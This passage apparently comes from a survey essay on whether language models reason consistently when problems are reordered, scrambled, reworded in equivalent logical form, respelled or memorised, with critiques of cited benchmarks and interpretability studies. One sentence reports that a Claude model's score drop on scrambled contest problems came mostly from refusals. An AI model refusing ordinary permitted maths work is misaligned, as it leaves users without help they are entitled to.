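People also find some orders easier. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which people preferred an order that let them draw a conclusion from each premise as soon as they read it, as the forward order does. In 1997, Vittorio Girotto and colleagues found that people were better at reasoning from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" to "not P" when "not Q" came first. Order made no significant difference when they reasoned from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q".

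Premise order also affects how models answer problems that tend to mislead people. When *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reversed the premises, most of the models tested committed significantly fewer fallacies.

Chen and colleagues conclude that premise order affects models much more than it affects people. But they did not give their puzzles to people, and the 1997 result concerns arguments with a single rule. Order also had no effect on GPT-4-turbo in the shortest proofs. A person proving a conclusion from 12 shuffled rules and 10 distracting ones, without taking notes, might well make mistakes too.

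### Reordered word problems

To build R-GSM, the same researchers reordered all but the last sentence in 220 GSM8K problems, each five to eight sentences long. They then adjusted the grammar and checked by hand that the answer stayed the same.

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, and spends half of the rest. He then triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. He starts with 50 bills, has 40 when he gets home, and has 20 after spending half. Those 20 bills are worth $400, which triples to $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills after the exchange but still says he lost them on the way home. All four models solved the original but failed on this version. In the published example, the model subtracts the ten bills last and gets 290.

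The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published percentages and may be off by one.

| Model | Original | Reordered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

GPT-4-turbo ignored the order of events in 45% of the problems it newly got wrong. In another 15%, it had trouble with a quantity the text had not yet given.

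These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering. A program tried alternative orders until one caused a model to fail, and the researchers used that order if it preserved the answer. A five-sentence problem with a fixed last sentence has 23 alternative orders, so the search had many chances to find one that caused a failure. The original order was not selected this way. R-GSM therefore shows that some harmless-looking orders cause errors, but measuring how often would require a random sample of valid orders.

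### Tests on newer models

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models facts about people standing in line, such as "James is in front of Andrew", and asked about the two people at the ends. The lines had from 4 to 1,024 people. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting) had to reply with just "yes" or "no". The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that matched the answer to the original prompt.

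| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 matching | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 93.4 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| New order | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| "In front of" becomes "behind" | 84.1 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |

Reordering the premises changed a few more answers than rerunning the problem unchanged, but it barely affected accuracy. Rewriting every statement like "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy far more.

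This does not contradict the 2024 results, because the original premises were already in random order. The experiment compares one shuffled order with another and never tests the forward order. The question also has a shortcut, since the person at the front appears in only one premise and that premise is enough to answer it.

In the same project, each prompt also listed everyone's names, and an early version of the program accidentally listed them in the order in which they stood. Qwen3.5-27B answered 90.5% of the questions correctly with that list and 77.3% with a shuffled one, although the premises were in random order both times. The forward order in the nonsense-word puzzles similarly reveals the sequence of the proof, so some of the drop from forward to shuffled order may come from losing a hint. A solver that could reliably find the proof would not need the hint, but the drop may be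 better evidence of the limits of a model's search than of inconsistency.

Reasoning before answering removes most of the difference, at least on problems of moderate size. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 problems about lines of up to 1,024 people and changed both the order and some of the wording of the prompts. Without reasoning, the model gave matching answers to 79.2% of the pairs. At high effort it matched on 99.4%, but it used an average of 3,455 reasoning tokens on the altered prompts and 2,052 on the originals. The altered versions seem to have been harder and so needed more reasoning, much as disguised puzzles take people longer. With 2,048 people, accuracy even at high effort was 94% on the originals and 65% on the altered versions. The researchers also altered those prompts in a slightly different way, so the length of the line may not be the only cause.

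Order still affects some reasoning models in harder puzzles. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on lists of statements of the form "either this or that is true". The models had to decide whether all the statements in a list could be true together and, if so, show how. They saw each list both in the order a program had built it and in a random order.

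The order significantly affected accuracy in all four types of puzzle, but shuffling did not always lower it. Shuffling raised accuracy in puzzles where many pairs of statements made two things equivalent. The researchers suggest that seeing related statements together led the models to commit too early to a wrong structure. In another type of puzzle, a single statement linked two otherwise separate groups, and its position made no significant difference. In their traces, the models often restated the problem as an unordered set of constraints before solving it, which would explain why the position didn't matter.

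The best order also differs between models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments that combine a generalisation with a particular case. For one type of argument, putting the particular case first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. Both models read left to right, so reading direction alone would not predict opposite effects, and their training must matter as well.

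### Scrambled contest problems

Golikov and colleagues' benchmark goes much further than moving premises. These are four of its 13 rules, applied to the pen problem:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the sentences | How many pens does she have left? She gives away five pens. Mara has three boxes with four pens in each. |
| Reverse the words | left? have she does pens many How pens. five away gives She each. in pens four with boxes three has Mara |
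| Reverse the letters in each word (second sentence) | ehS sevig yawa evif .snep |
| Alternate the letters of two problems ("Mara has" and "Tomas ha") | MTaormaa sh ahsa |

Other rules write the text around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth across a grid.

Golikov and colleagues applied the rules to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and tested eight models. Averaged over all 13 rules, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open models. Claude Opus 4.6's drop came mostly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting.

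### Decoding as extra work

A model has to decode these problems as well as solve them. If we ignore lucky guesses, its chance of success is

P(correct) = P(decodes the text) × P(solves the problem, given the decoded text).

The first factor can be small even for a model that makes few mistakes. If it decodes each of 300 characters with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it will recover the whole text in only about 5% of attempts. With 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 74%. An error in a digit usually matters, though one in a letter is often harmless.

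Golikov and colleagues judge difficulty by what a person could do with pen and paper. People can see individual letters, while a model receives tokens, which often cover whole words. Scrambling breaks those words into unfamiliar fragments, so a task that is easy for a person may be a lot of work for a model.

Comparing two of the grid rules separates the difficulty of decoding from the difficulty of the mathematics. Under one rule, the text runs along the rows, with every second row reversed. Under the other, it runs down and up the columns. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with rows and 65% with columns, while Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. The problems are the same once decoded, so the difficulty of decoding, rather than of the mathematics, can explain the difference.

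A model that fails to decode the text cannot carry out a simple procedure over a long passage, which matters to anyone who wants it to follow instructions exactly. But this failure isn't evidence that the model would solve a problem in one form and reason wrongly about an equivalent one. Success is also weaker evidence of consistent reasoning than it may seem, because a model that has decoded the text has the familiar wording again and could recall a memorised solution.

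Decoding the rearranged text might also make the later reasoning worse. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems arranged around a rectangle and solved none of them. Some of those attempts probably hit the 32,000-token limit. Qwen3-30B averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column version, so the limit is unlikely to explain most of its failures there.

To study long traces without any decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated, unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, which had 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when they had to solve others first. In the three open models whose attention the researchers could examine, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems, though this does not prove that it caused the errors. If decoding has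 the same effect, a model could recover a scrambled problem perfectly and still be less likely to solve it.

### Reversed sentences and scrambled letters

Reversing the sentences is the closest of the 13 rules to reordering premises. Each sentence stays readable, so the model has very little to decode. But reversal changes the problem more than a careful reordering does, because it puts the question first, separates pronouns from the names they refer to, and can put events in reverse order, as in the pen problem. The model has to restore the original order, or at least keep track of it, to understand the problem.

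The average drops are weak evidence about the effect of reversing sentences, because only one of the 13 rules does this, while six rearrange individual letters. Even if a model failed every problem with reversed sentences, that rule would add less than eight percentage points to its average drop, so most of Nemotron-7B's 53% must come from other rules. The most extreme failures that Golikov and colleagues describe involve letters. For example, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0% when the letters of two problems alternated or ran in a zigzag. Golikov and colleagues discuss reversed sentences together with reversed words and letters, and report only that all the open models lost accuracy on the group. The logic puzzles are better evidence about the effect of order itself, because a model can solve them without first restoring the original order.

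## Logic puzzles in equivalent form and unfamiliar words

Reordering leaves each premise as it was. The rules of logic also allow a premise to change form, provided the new sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the old one. Tests of language models often use these four rules:

| Rule | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | If it is raining, the ground is wet. | If the ground is not wet, it is not raining. |
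| Double negation | The ground is wet. | It is not the case that the ground is not wet. |
| De Morgan's laws | It is not both raining and snowing. | Either it is not raining or it is not snowing. |
| Quantifier rewriting | Not every street is wet. | At least one street is not wet. |

The two versions support the same conclusions, but a solver may need different steps to reach them, so logically equivalent problems are not always strictly isomorphic.

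### Five versions of each question

Gu and Chen's benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 question families and uses all four rules. Every family has a base question, a double negation and a question that reverses the answer ("Is the ground not wet?"). The other two versions vary by family. Contraposition appears in 290 families, quantifier rewriting in 60 and De Morgan's laws in 50, while 300 families have a passive-voice version ("Is the ground made wet?"), which changes the grammar without adding a negation. The table gives percentages for models tested in April 2026.

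| Model | Base questions correct | Whole family correct | Contraposition | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
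| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly every base question correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. Gu and Chen conclude that accuracy alone is not enough to evaluate logical reasoning.

Independent errors would produce almost exactly this figure. Multiplying GPT-5.4-mini's rates for the three versions found in every family gives 0.989 × 0.846 × 0.946 ≈ 0.79. The other two depend on the family. The published counts fit a benchmark in which 240 families combine contraposition with the passive, 60 combine quantifier rewriting with the passive, and 50 combine De Morgan's laws with contraposition. Averaged over the families, the product for these two versions is

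(240 × 0.724 × 0.987 + 60 × 0.900 × 0.987 + 50 × 1.000 × 0.724) / 350 ≈ 0.75.

Multiplying the two results gives about 59%, and pairing the rules differently changes this by less than one percentage point. The published 60.3% has a margin of error of about five points.

The low score therefore adds little to the separate rates, since it reflects the model's difficulty with contraposition and double negation. If every version had been as easy as the base question and errors were independent, about 95% of families would have been fully correct. The rates also imply roughly 160 bad answers among the reformulations, spread over 139 inconsistent families, so most of those families contain just one. For o4-mini, the same calculation predicts that about 93% of families would be fully correct. The actual figure was higher, at 96.9%, because the model's few errors tend to fall in the same families.

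The separate rates may not match their stated definition. The paper defines them as counting families in which the model answered both the base question and the reformulation correctly. Under that definition, o4-mini's rate on the answer-reversing questions, which every family has, could not exceed its 98.6% on the base questions, but it is 99.1%. The rates may instead count reformulations whose answer agrees with the base answer, even if both are wrong. GPT-5.4-mini got only about four base questions wrong, so the choice of definition barely affects the estimate.

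### What more reasoning changed

Raising the reasoning effort lifted GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%. Asking the model to think step by step raised it to only 61.7%.

For the larger GPT-5.4, more effort left the total at 86.6% but changed which families it got right. Consistency rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation, where a question might negate "cats are mammals" three times. It also rose from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies and from 86% to 100% on basic propositional logic. On quantifiers it fell from 92% to 20% (from 46 of 50 families to 10) because of the wrong "cannot be determined" answers described earlier. Without the quantifier families, GPT-5.4's consistency would have risen from 85.7% to 97.7%.

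The drop on quantifiers is mostly a loss of accuracy that appears even before any rewriting. With high reasoning, the model wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions. Rewriting them with double negation made this worse, raising the count to 38 of 50.

Some of this caution might be defensible. In everyday speech, most people would infer "some unicorns are white" from "all unicorns are white". Modern logic does not allow this inference, because there may be no unicorns. If the quantifier questions include steps from "all" to "some", a model that reasons longer could be applying the stricter convention. This would not explain its caution on questions without such a step.

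### Equivalent premises, unequal difficulty

Contraposition can add a step to the solution. In the original version of the rain question, the rule applies directly:

1. If it is raining, the ground is wet.
2. It is raining.
3. So the ground is wet.

Logicians call this *modus ponens*. In the rewritten version the rule starts from the ground not being wet, which nobody has stated, so the solver has to reason backwards:

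1. If the ground is not wet, it is not raining.
2. It is raining.
3. Suppose the ground were not wet. Then it would not be raining.
4. That contradicts the second premise, so the ground is wet.

This is *modus tollens*, and people find it much harder than modus ponens. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, gave people and models short arguments of both kinds about everyday events. People were right 90.1% of the time on modus ponens and 62.8% on modus tollens. That 27-point gap is close to the one between GPT-5.4-mini's base accuracy and its score on contraposition. The match is partly luck because the questions differed, but the result shows that a reasoner can lose this much accuracy because of an argument's form. OpenAI's o1 scored 100% on modus ponens and 77.5% on modus tollens. It made errors only on questions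 about what is certain, and none on plain statements.

Difficulty of this kind does not explain every model's errors. "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book" is equivalent to "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book". Wang and Shi measured how much probability each open model gave to the right answer, out of the total for "yes" and "no". The model they list as mistral-8x7b averaged 96% on arguments with "or" but only 2% on modus tollens. People scored 69% and 63% on the same two forms. A model that couldn't tell whether modus tollens arguments were valid might average around 50%, but an average of 2% means that it gave a high probability to the wrong answer for nearly every valid argument of that form.

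*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a 2026 paper, also points out that negated questions can encourage a model to agree with the person asking. For example, "Is it not correct that the ground is wet?" sounds like a request for a yes. The paper therefore also uses more neutral pairs, such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". CRTBench's double negations begin with "Is it NOT the case that", so some of the errors on them may come from this effect rather than from miscounting the negations.

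Contraposition assumes that "if" has its textbook logical meaning. "If you are hungry, there are biscuits in the cupboard" would become "if there are no biscuits in the cupboard, you are not hungry", which nobody would infer. Treating these two sentences as equivalent would be a mistake. Rules about rain and wet ground avoid this problem. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 313 people with 25 models in four languages. The people adjusted their reading of "if" to the context, while the models mostly kept to its literal logical meaning.

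Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, argue that difficulty is not the main reason models change their answers. They rewrote the rules in multi-step deduction puzzles using double negation, De Morgan's laws and material implication, which turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B". For a mixed set, they chose the type of rewrite at random at each step. Depending on the model, between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed between the original puzzles and the mixed set, about 20 percentage points more than when they reran the originals. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points, so the rewritten puzzles were harder for the models on average.

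To remove that difference in difficulty, Liu and colleagues compared two rewritten sets, the mixed one and the one that used only material implication. Qwen3-Next-80B answered 19.2% of puzzles differently between the two sets, while rerunning changed just 2.6% of its answers. For o3, 12.5% of answers went from right to wrong between the sets and 10.8% went from wrong to right. Liu and colleagues reason that if difficulty were driving the changes, most of them should go in one direction.

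This shows only that the two sets were about equally hard on average. One puzzle may be easier with "or" and the next easier with a double negation, which would produce changes in both directions. The comparison with reruns is strong evidence that the form of a puzzle affects the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to see that two forms were equivalent or understood both but made a mistake on the harder one.

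### Memorised knights and knaves

Most tests for memorisation have to guess what a model saw in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this by training the models on the puzzles themselves. The puzzles concern knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Here is a small one:

> Ann says, "Ben is a knave." Ben says, "Ann is a knight and I am a knight." Who is what?

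If Ben were a knight, both of them would be knights, but then Ann's statement would be false. So Ben is a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight. Changing "and" to "or" in Ben's statement reverses the solution, making Ann the knave and Ben the knight. A model that has memorised the first puzzle will probably get the second one wrong.

Xie and colleagues altered each puzzle in six ways. Four of the changes keep the logical structure: using unusual names, replacing "knight" and "knave" with other words, reordering the statements, and swapping the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. The other two replace a whole statement or one part of it, and a program checks that the solution changes. The resulting puzzles are not isomorphic to the originals, but they are better for detecting recalled answers, because the original answer is now wrong.

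The memorisation score, which Xie and colleagues call LiMem, is

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change).

This measure is the share of all puzzles that the model solves in the original form but not in the altered one. Like the loss rate for renamed variables, it includes lucky successes that the model could not repeat. Comparing puzzles from the training set with new ones helps account for this luck, which should affect both.

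After training, the models generally scored higher on puzzles they had seen than on new ones. The score on the training set reached about 50% for puzzles with eight people. The score was higher when the solution changed than when only the language did, as we would expect if the models were recalling answers. Swapping the roles was an exception, with Llama3-8B scoring about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model kept assuming that knights tell the truth. Misleading variable names seem to interfere with mathematics in a similar way.

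The same training also taught the models to solve puzzles they had never seen. Before training, GPT-4o-mini solved almost no puzzles with eight people. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no explanations, it solved 52% of new ones. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of this size, so it could not have memorised enough of them to reach that score. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was wrong, perhaps because many of those answers still gave some people the right role. GPT-4o-mini did not improve in a similar test.

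Memorisation and reasoning can grow together. The memorisation score is the share of training puzzles a model solves, multiplied by the share of those it fails once they are altered. Suppose that early in training a model solves 20% of the puzzles and fails half of those when altered, for a score of 10%. Later it solves all of them and fails 40% when altered, for a score of 40%. The share it solves in both forms has also risen, from 10% to 60%. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in Llama3-8B, whose score rose during training while its failure rate on altered versions of solved puzzles fell.

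Other experiments also suggest that memorisation need not impair reasoning. In *Memory Dial* (2026), training that put more pressure on models to memorise barely changed their accuracy on unseen items. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) edited models to remove memorised text. Their performance on memorised passages fell to 3–16% of its original level, while their performance on logical reasoning stayed at 95–106%. Performance on arithmetic-heavy tests fell to 66–74%, so a model may depend on memory for arithmetic even when it doesn't for logic.

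A model that fails an altered version of a puzzle from its training data may well have recalled the original answer. But the failure does not show that the model cannot reason about such puzzles, since it may reason about some and recall the answers to others.

### Respelled languages

A model can also know something useful about a problem it hasn't seen before. In a linguistics olympiad, contestants get a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, work out the grammar, and translate new sentences. A model that already knows the language can translate the new sentences without working out the grammar from the examples.

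In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled the foreign words in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, making up to six new versions of each. Each respelling swaps letters consistently throughout a problem. The swaps must preserve any sound patterns that the grammar depends on. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u. A respelling can exchange the pair e and i with the pair o and u, but splitting either pair would hide the pattern from the solver. Experts wrote separate rules for each problem and left names unchanged, along with any borrowed words that a solver might need as clues.

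The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, and GPT-5 had the highest score on the respelled ones, at 48%. The largest drops were for widely spoken languages, at 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one. Khouja and colleagues also removed the examples needed to solve the problems. Without those examples, GPT-4o still got 7% of the hard-to-guess questions right in the original spelling, partly by translating from languages it knew, such as Welsh, but it got only 1% right after respelling.

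Accuracy also fell by a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online, so recalled answers cannot explain the whole effect, and knowledge of the languages is a better explanation. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered 53 olympiad puzzles, including by deleting examples, and found that three frontier models sometimes gave answers they could not have derived from the altered text. The experiment could not show whether the models had memorised the published answer or knew the language.

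Respelling preserves all the information needed to solve the puzzle, so the new versions are close to strictly isomorphic to the originals, but it removes the help that comes from already knowing the language. A Finnish speaker would also do worse on a Finnish puzzle after respelling, without reasoning any less consistently. The drop in scores mainly shows that the original scores overstate how well models can infer grammar from examples.

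Some of the drop may come from the strange spelling itself. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either an original or a respelled version of one of six fairly easy problems, and the respelled group scored 5.7 points lower. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same problems, while the average loss across all models was 8.6. The human result is uncertain because there were so few people and problems, but it provides no evidence that reasoning models are more sensitive to respelling than people are.

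Models might also struggle because tokenizers break unfamiliar words into unhelpful tokens. To test this, Khouja and colleagues split the foreign words into single letters for the model Aya-23-35B. Its accuracy did not improve, and they concluded that tokenization was not the cause. But the model had solved only 8.7% of the original questions and 5.0% of the respelled ones before this change, so the test could hardly rule out tokenization.

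GPT-5's score fell to 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted only its worst result on each question across the different spellings. Part of this fall would occur even if the spelling never changed, because the score uses the worst of several results.

### The same steps in another science

Science problems also mix knowledge with reasoning. In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tried to separate the two with 144 pairs of problems from different sciences. The problems in a pair are meant to require the same sequence of steps but entirely different facts. In one pair, the first problem is to find the pressure of a gas from its amount, temperature and volume, using PV = nRT. The second is to find the pH of a weak acid, using pH = −log√(KₐC). In both, the solver recalls a formula, substitutes the values and computes the result. The match is much looser than strict isomorphism, since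 the first calculation needs only multiplication and division and the second needs a square root and a logarithm.

Abdaljalil and colleagues compared reasoning and standard configurations in five pairs of models, two of which used the same model with reasoning switched on and off. A *gain* is a problem that only the reasoning configuration solved. They argue that if reasoning improved the procedure, gains should appear on both problems in a pair, whereas a gain on just one suggests better recall of the facts for that problem. In 63 of the 69 cases where a problem pair showed any gain, only one of the two problems did. They conclude that 91.3% of the gains depend on knowledge.

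But random gains would produce the same pattern. The five comparisons cover 288 problems each, or 1,440 in all, and the reasoning configurations gained on 75 of them. Gains this rare would seldom land on both halves of a pair by chance. If they fell at random, about 97% of the pairs with a gain would have it on one side only, compared with the 91.3% observed. About two pairs would have gains on both sides by chance, and six did. If anything, this is weak evidence that some gains carry over between sciences, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

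Many of the gains may be random. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 correct answers but lost 20, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gained eight and lost nine. The models ran only once per problem in each mode, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed on a rerun. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, the reasoning model o3-mini gained 16 correct answers and lost 87, so its gains are exceptions to a large overall decline.

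At least one published pair also has an error in its answer key. Both problems ask for the probability that a sample average falls within a certain range. The key correctly lists 0.6247 for the first problem, about oxygen intake. It lists the same answer for the second, about salt solutions, but that problem uses different numbers and the correct answer is about 0.878. A model that solved both would get credit for only one, which could make a gain in reasoning look like a gain in knowledge. The pair also breaks the benchmark's rule that the two problems must require different facts, since both depend on the same theorem about sample averages.

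The design could still work with checked answers and repeated runs. Supplying the formulas for both problems would test the explanation more directly. If a model misses the acid problem only because it cannot recall the formula, giving it the formula should remove the difference.

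## Why answers change, and attempts to prevent it

When a model solves the pens version of a problem but misses the lemons version, researchers can't tell from the answers alone where its processing went wrong. With an open model, they can record its internal calculations for both versions, find where the calculations begin to differ, and test whether undoing the difference restores the right answer. Other researchers have tried to keep the answer from changing through training, voting or rewriting the problem, and their results also provide evidence about the cause.

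### Tracing a changed answer through the layers

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) paired 677 GSM8K problems with restated versions, 341 with the characters' names replaced and 336 with numbers reworded, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered both versions at temperature 0. Answers went from right to wrong on 28.8% of problems for Qwen2.5-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 45.1% for Mistral-7B.

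Mistral's rate looks too high for that definition. A problem can go from right to wrong only if the model solved the original, so for 63.1% of answers to flip on reworded numbers, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals. *Finding the Cracks* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured only 46% accuracy for the same model on GSM8K. Han and colleagues may have had easier problems or a better prompt, or their count may include changes from one wrong answer to another. Mistral's accuracy on their original problems would settle this, but they don't report it.

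To find where the two versions part, they used a method called the logit lens. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state, and the final hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. The logit lens applies that last step early, after layer l:

p(l) = softmax(W × h(l)).

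Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, W is the matrix that the model normally applies only after its last layer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Han and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the most probable token differed between the two versions.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, reworded numbers | First differing layer, flipped pairs | First differing layer, other pairs |
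|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 17.2 | 19.5 |

The difference appeared about two layers earlier in flipped pairs, but its timing is a poor predictor of flips. Given a random flipped pair and a random pair that didn't flip, choosing the one that diverged earlier identifies the flip only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this small advantage could come from mixing the two kinds of change, since rewording numbers caused more flips than changing names and may also disturb the early layers more.

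### What the interventions repaired

Han and colleagues then used *activation patching* on 60 flipped problems per model. They ran the original problem, saved its hidden states, and copied them, one layer at a time, into the run on the variant at the positions where the two diverged. This restored the right answer for 43 of the 60 problems in Llama-3, three in Mistral and none in Qwen. They call Llama's failures localised and the others distributed or entangled.

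The complete failure in Qwen is surprising, because copying the states of every changed token at the first layer nearly turns the variant back into the original, which the model had solved. Rewording "$5" as "5 dollars" changes the token order, so it may have been unclear which state should replace which.

Another experiment by Han and colleagues casts doubt on the "localised" label. They switched off one part of one layer at a time. In Llama-3, switching off the attention part, which moves information between tokens, restored the right answer at an average of nearly six different layers per problem. An error that can be removed at any of several layers may have no particular location. The model may have been so close to the right answer that almost any disturbance could correct it. Patching with states from an unrelated problem would help to test this.

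Lasting repairs fixed far fewer flips than patching. One method, called steering, adds the average difference between original and variant states to the model's states on each new problem. It fixed 27 of 222 flips in Llama-3 (12.2%), 14 of 195 in Qwen (7.2%) and 16 of 305 in Mistral (5.2%). Retraining a few layers did about as well. Han and colleagues take the order of these results as support for their three categories, but each category contains only one model, and the difference between Llama and Qwen could be chance (p ≈ 0.09). Patching also has the advantage of using states from a successful run on the same problem, which no practical repair can do.

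### One sum in three formats

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether a model uses different internal mechanisms for different forms of a problem. They gave three Llama models the same one-step calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and required the models to answer immediately. The format had a large effect on accuracy. Of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems.

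Naganna and colleagues found a small set of neurons, the individual units within a layer, that mattered for arithmetic in all three formats. They then took problems that the model solved in one format and missed in another, and copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the formats share one arithmetic circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state.

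However, the copied activity may already contain the finished answer. It came from the second half of the network, and by layer 19 of 32 a simple classifier could decode the answer from the hidden state more than half the time. The transplant therefore shows that the formats share the components that produce the answer, but not that the failed calculation was nearly right. If the same neurons give the right result once their activity is corrected, the error probably starts earlier, in the input they receive.

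In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate setting up a calculation from carrying it out. When models with 1 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without written steps, most of their failures came from the arithmetic. On the pen problem, such a model would more often set up 3 × 4 − 5 than get the answer, seven. So a model's answer can change when a problem is restated even if it sets up the same calculation, at least when it shows no working.

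### From small models to large ones

These internal studies cover models of at most 8 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's weights and the experiments are expensive. Their flip rates are a poor guide to larger models. As described earlier, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about one point with new names and numbers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini. The internal causes may also differ. Han and colleagues found different patterns in three models of nearly the same size, so there is little reason to expect any one of those patterns in a model a hundred times larger.

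Consistency depends on training as well as size. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each of 100 contest problems, with 16 attempts at each paraphrase. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases at least once for 26% of the problems. This rose to 58% after they trained it on traces from a stronger model, and the version that Qwen released, which had further training, reached 84%. Among problems with at least one solved paraphrase, the share that also had an unsolved one fell from 51% to 6%.

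That last figure would fall as accuracy rose, even if paraphrasing had no effect. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, whatever the wording, it will solve a given paraphrase at least once in 16 tries with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%. About 81% of the problems it solves in some wording will then have another wording that it fails in all 16 tries. If its chance per attempt rises to 30%, that share drops to 1%. Much of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore be a gain in accuracy.

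### Training on programs

Zhou and colleagues examined whether training could teach a model to treat equivalent problems alike. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs. The "concrete" training data kept the problems' names and numbers, while the "masked" data replaced them with typed variables such as "alice_books". The researchers then tested the models on ReasonAgain's variants, which have new numbers but need the same program. The table gives accuracy in percent.

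| Model | Training | Original problems | New numbers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 83.6 | 69.2 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Concrete | 88.2 | 74.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Masked | 88.2 | 74.6 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 58.2 | 49.6 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Concrete | 61.0 | 53.7 | 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Masked | 60.9 | 53.7 | 7.2 |

Accuracy rose on both sets, and the gap between them hardly changed. But results became more uniform within families, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to fail the same way each time.

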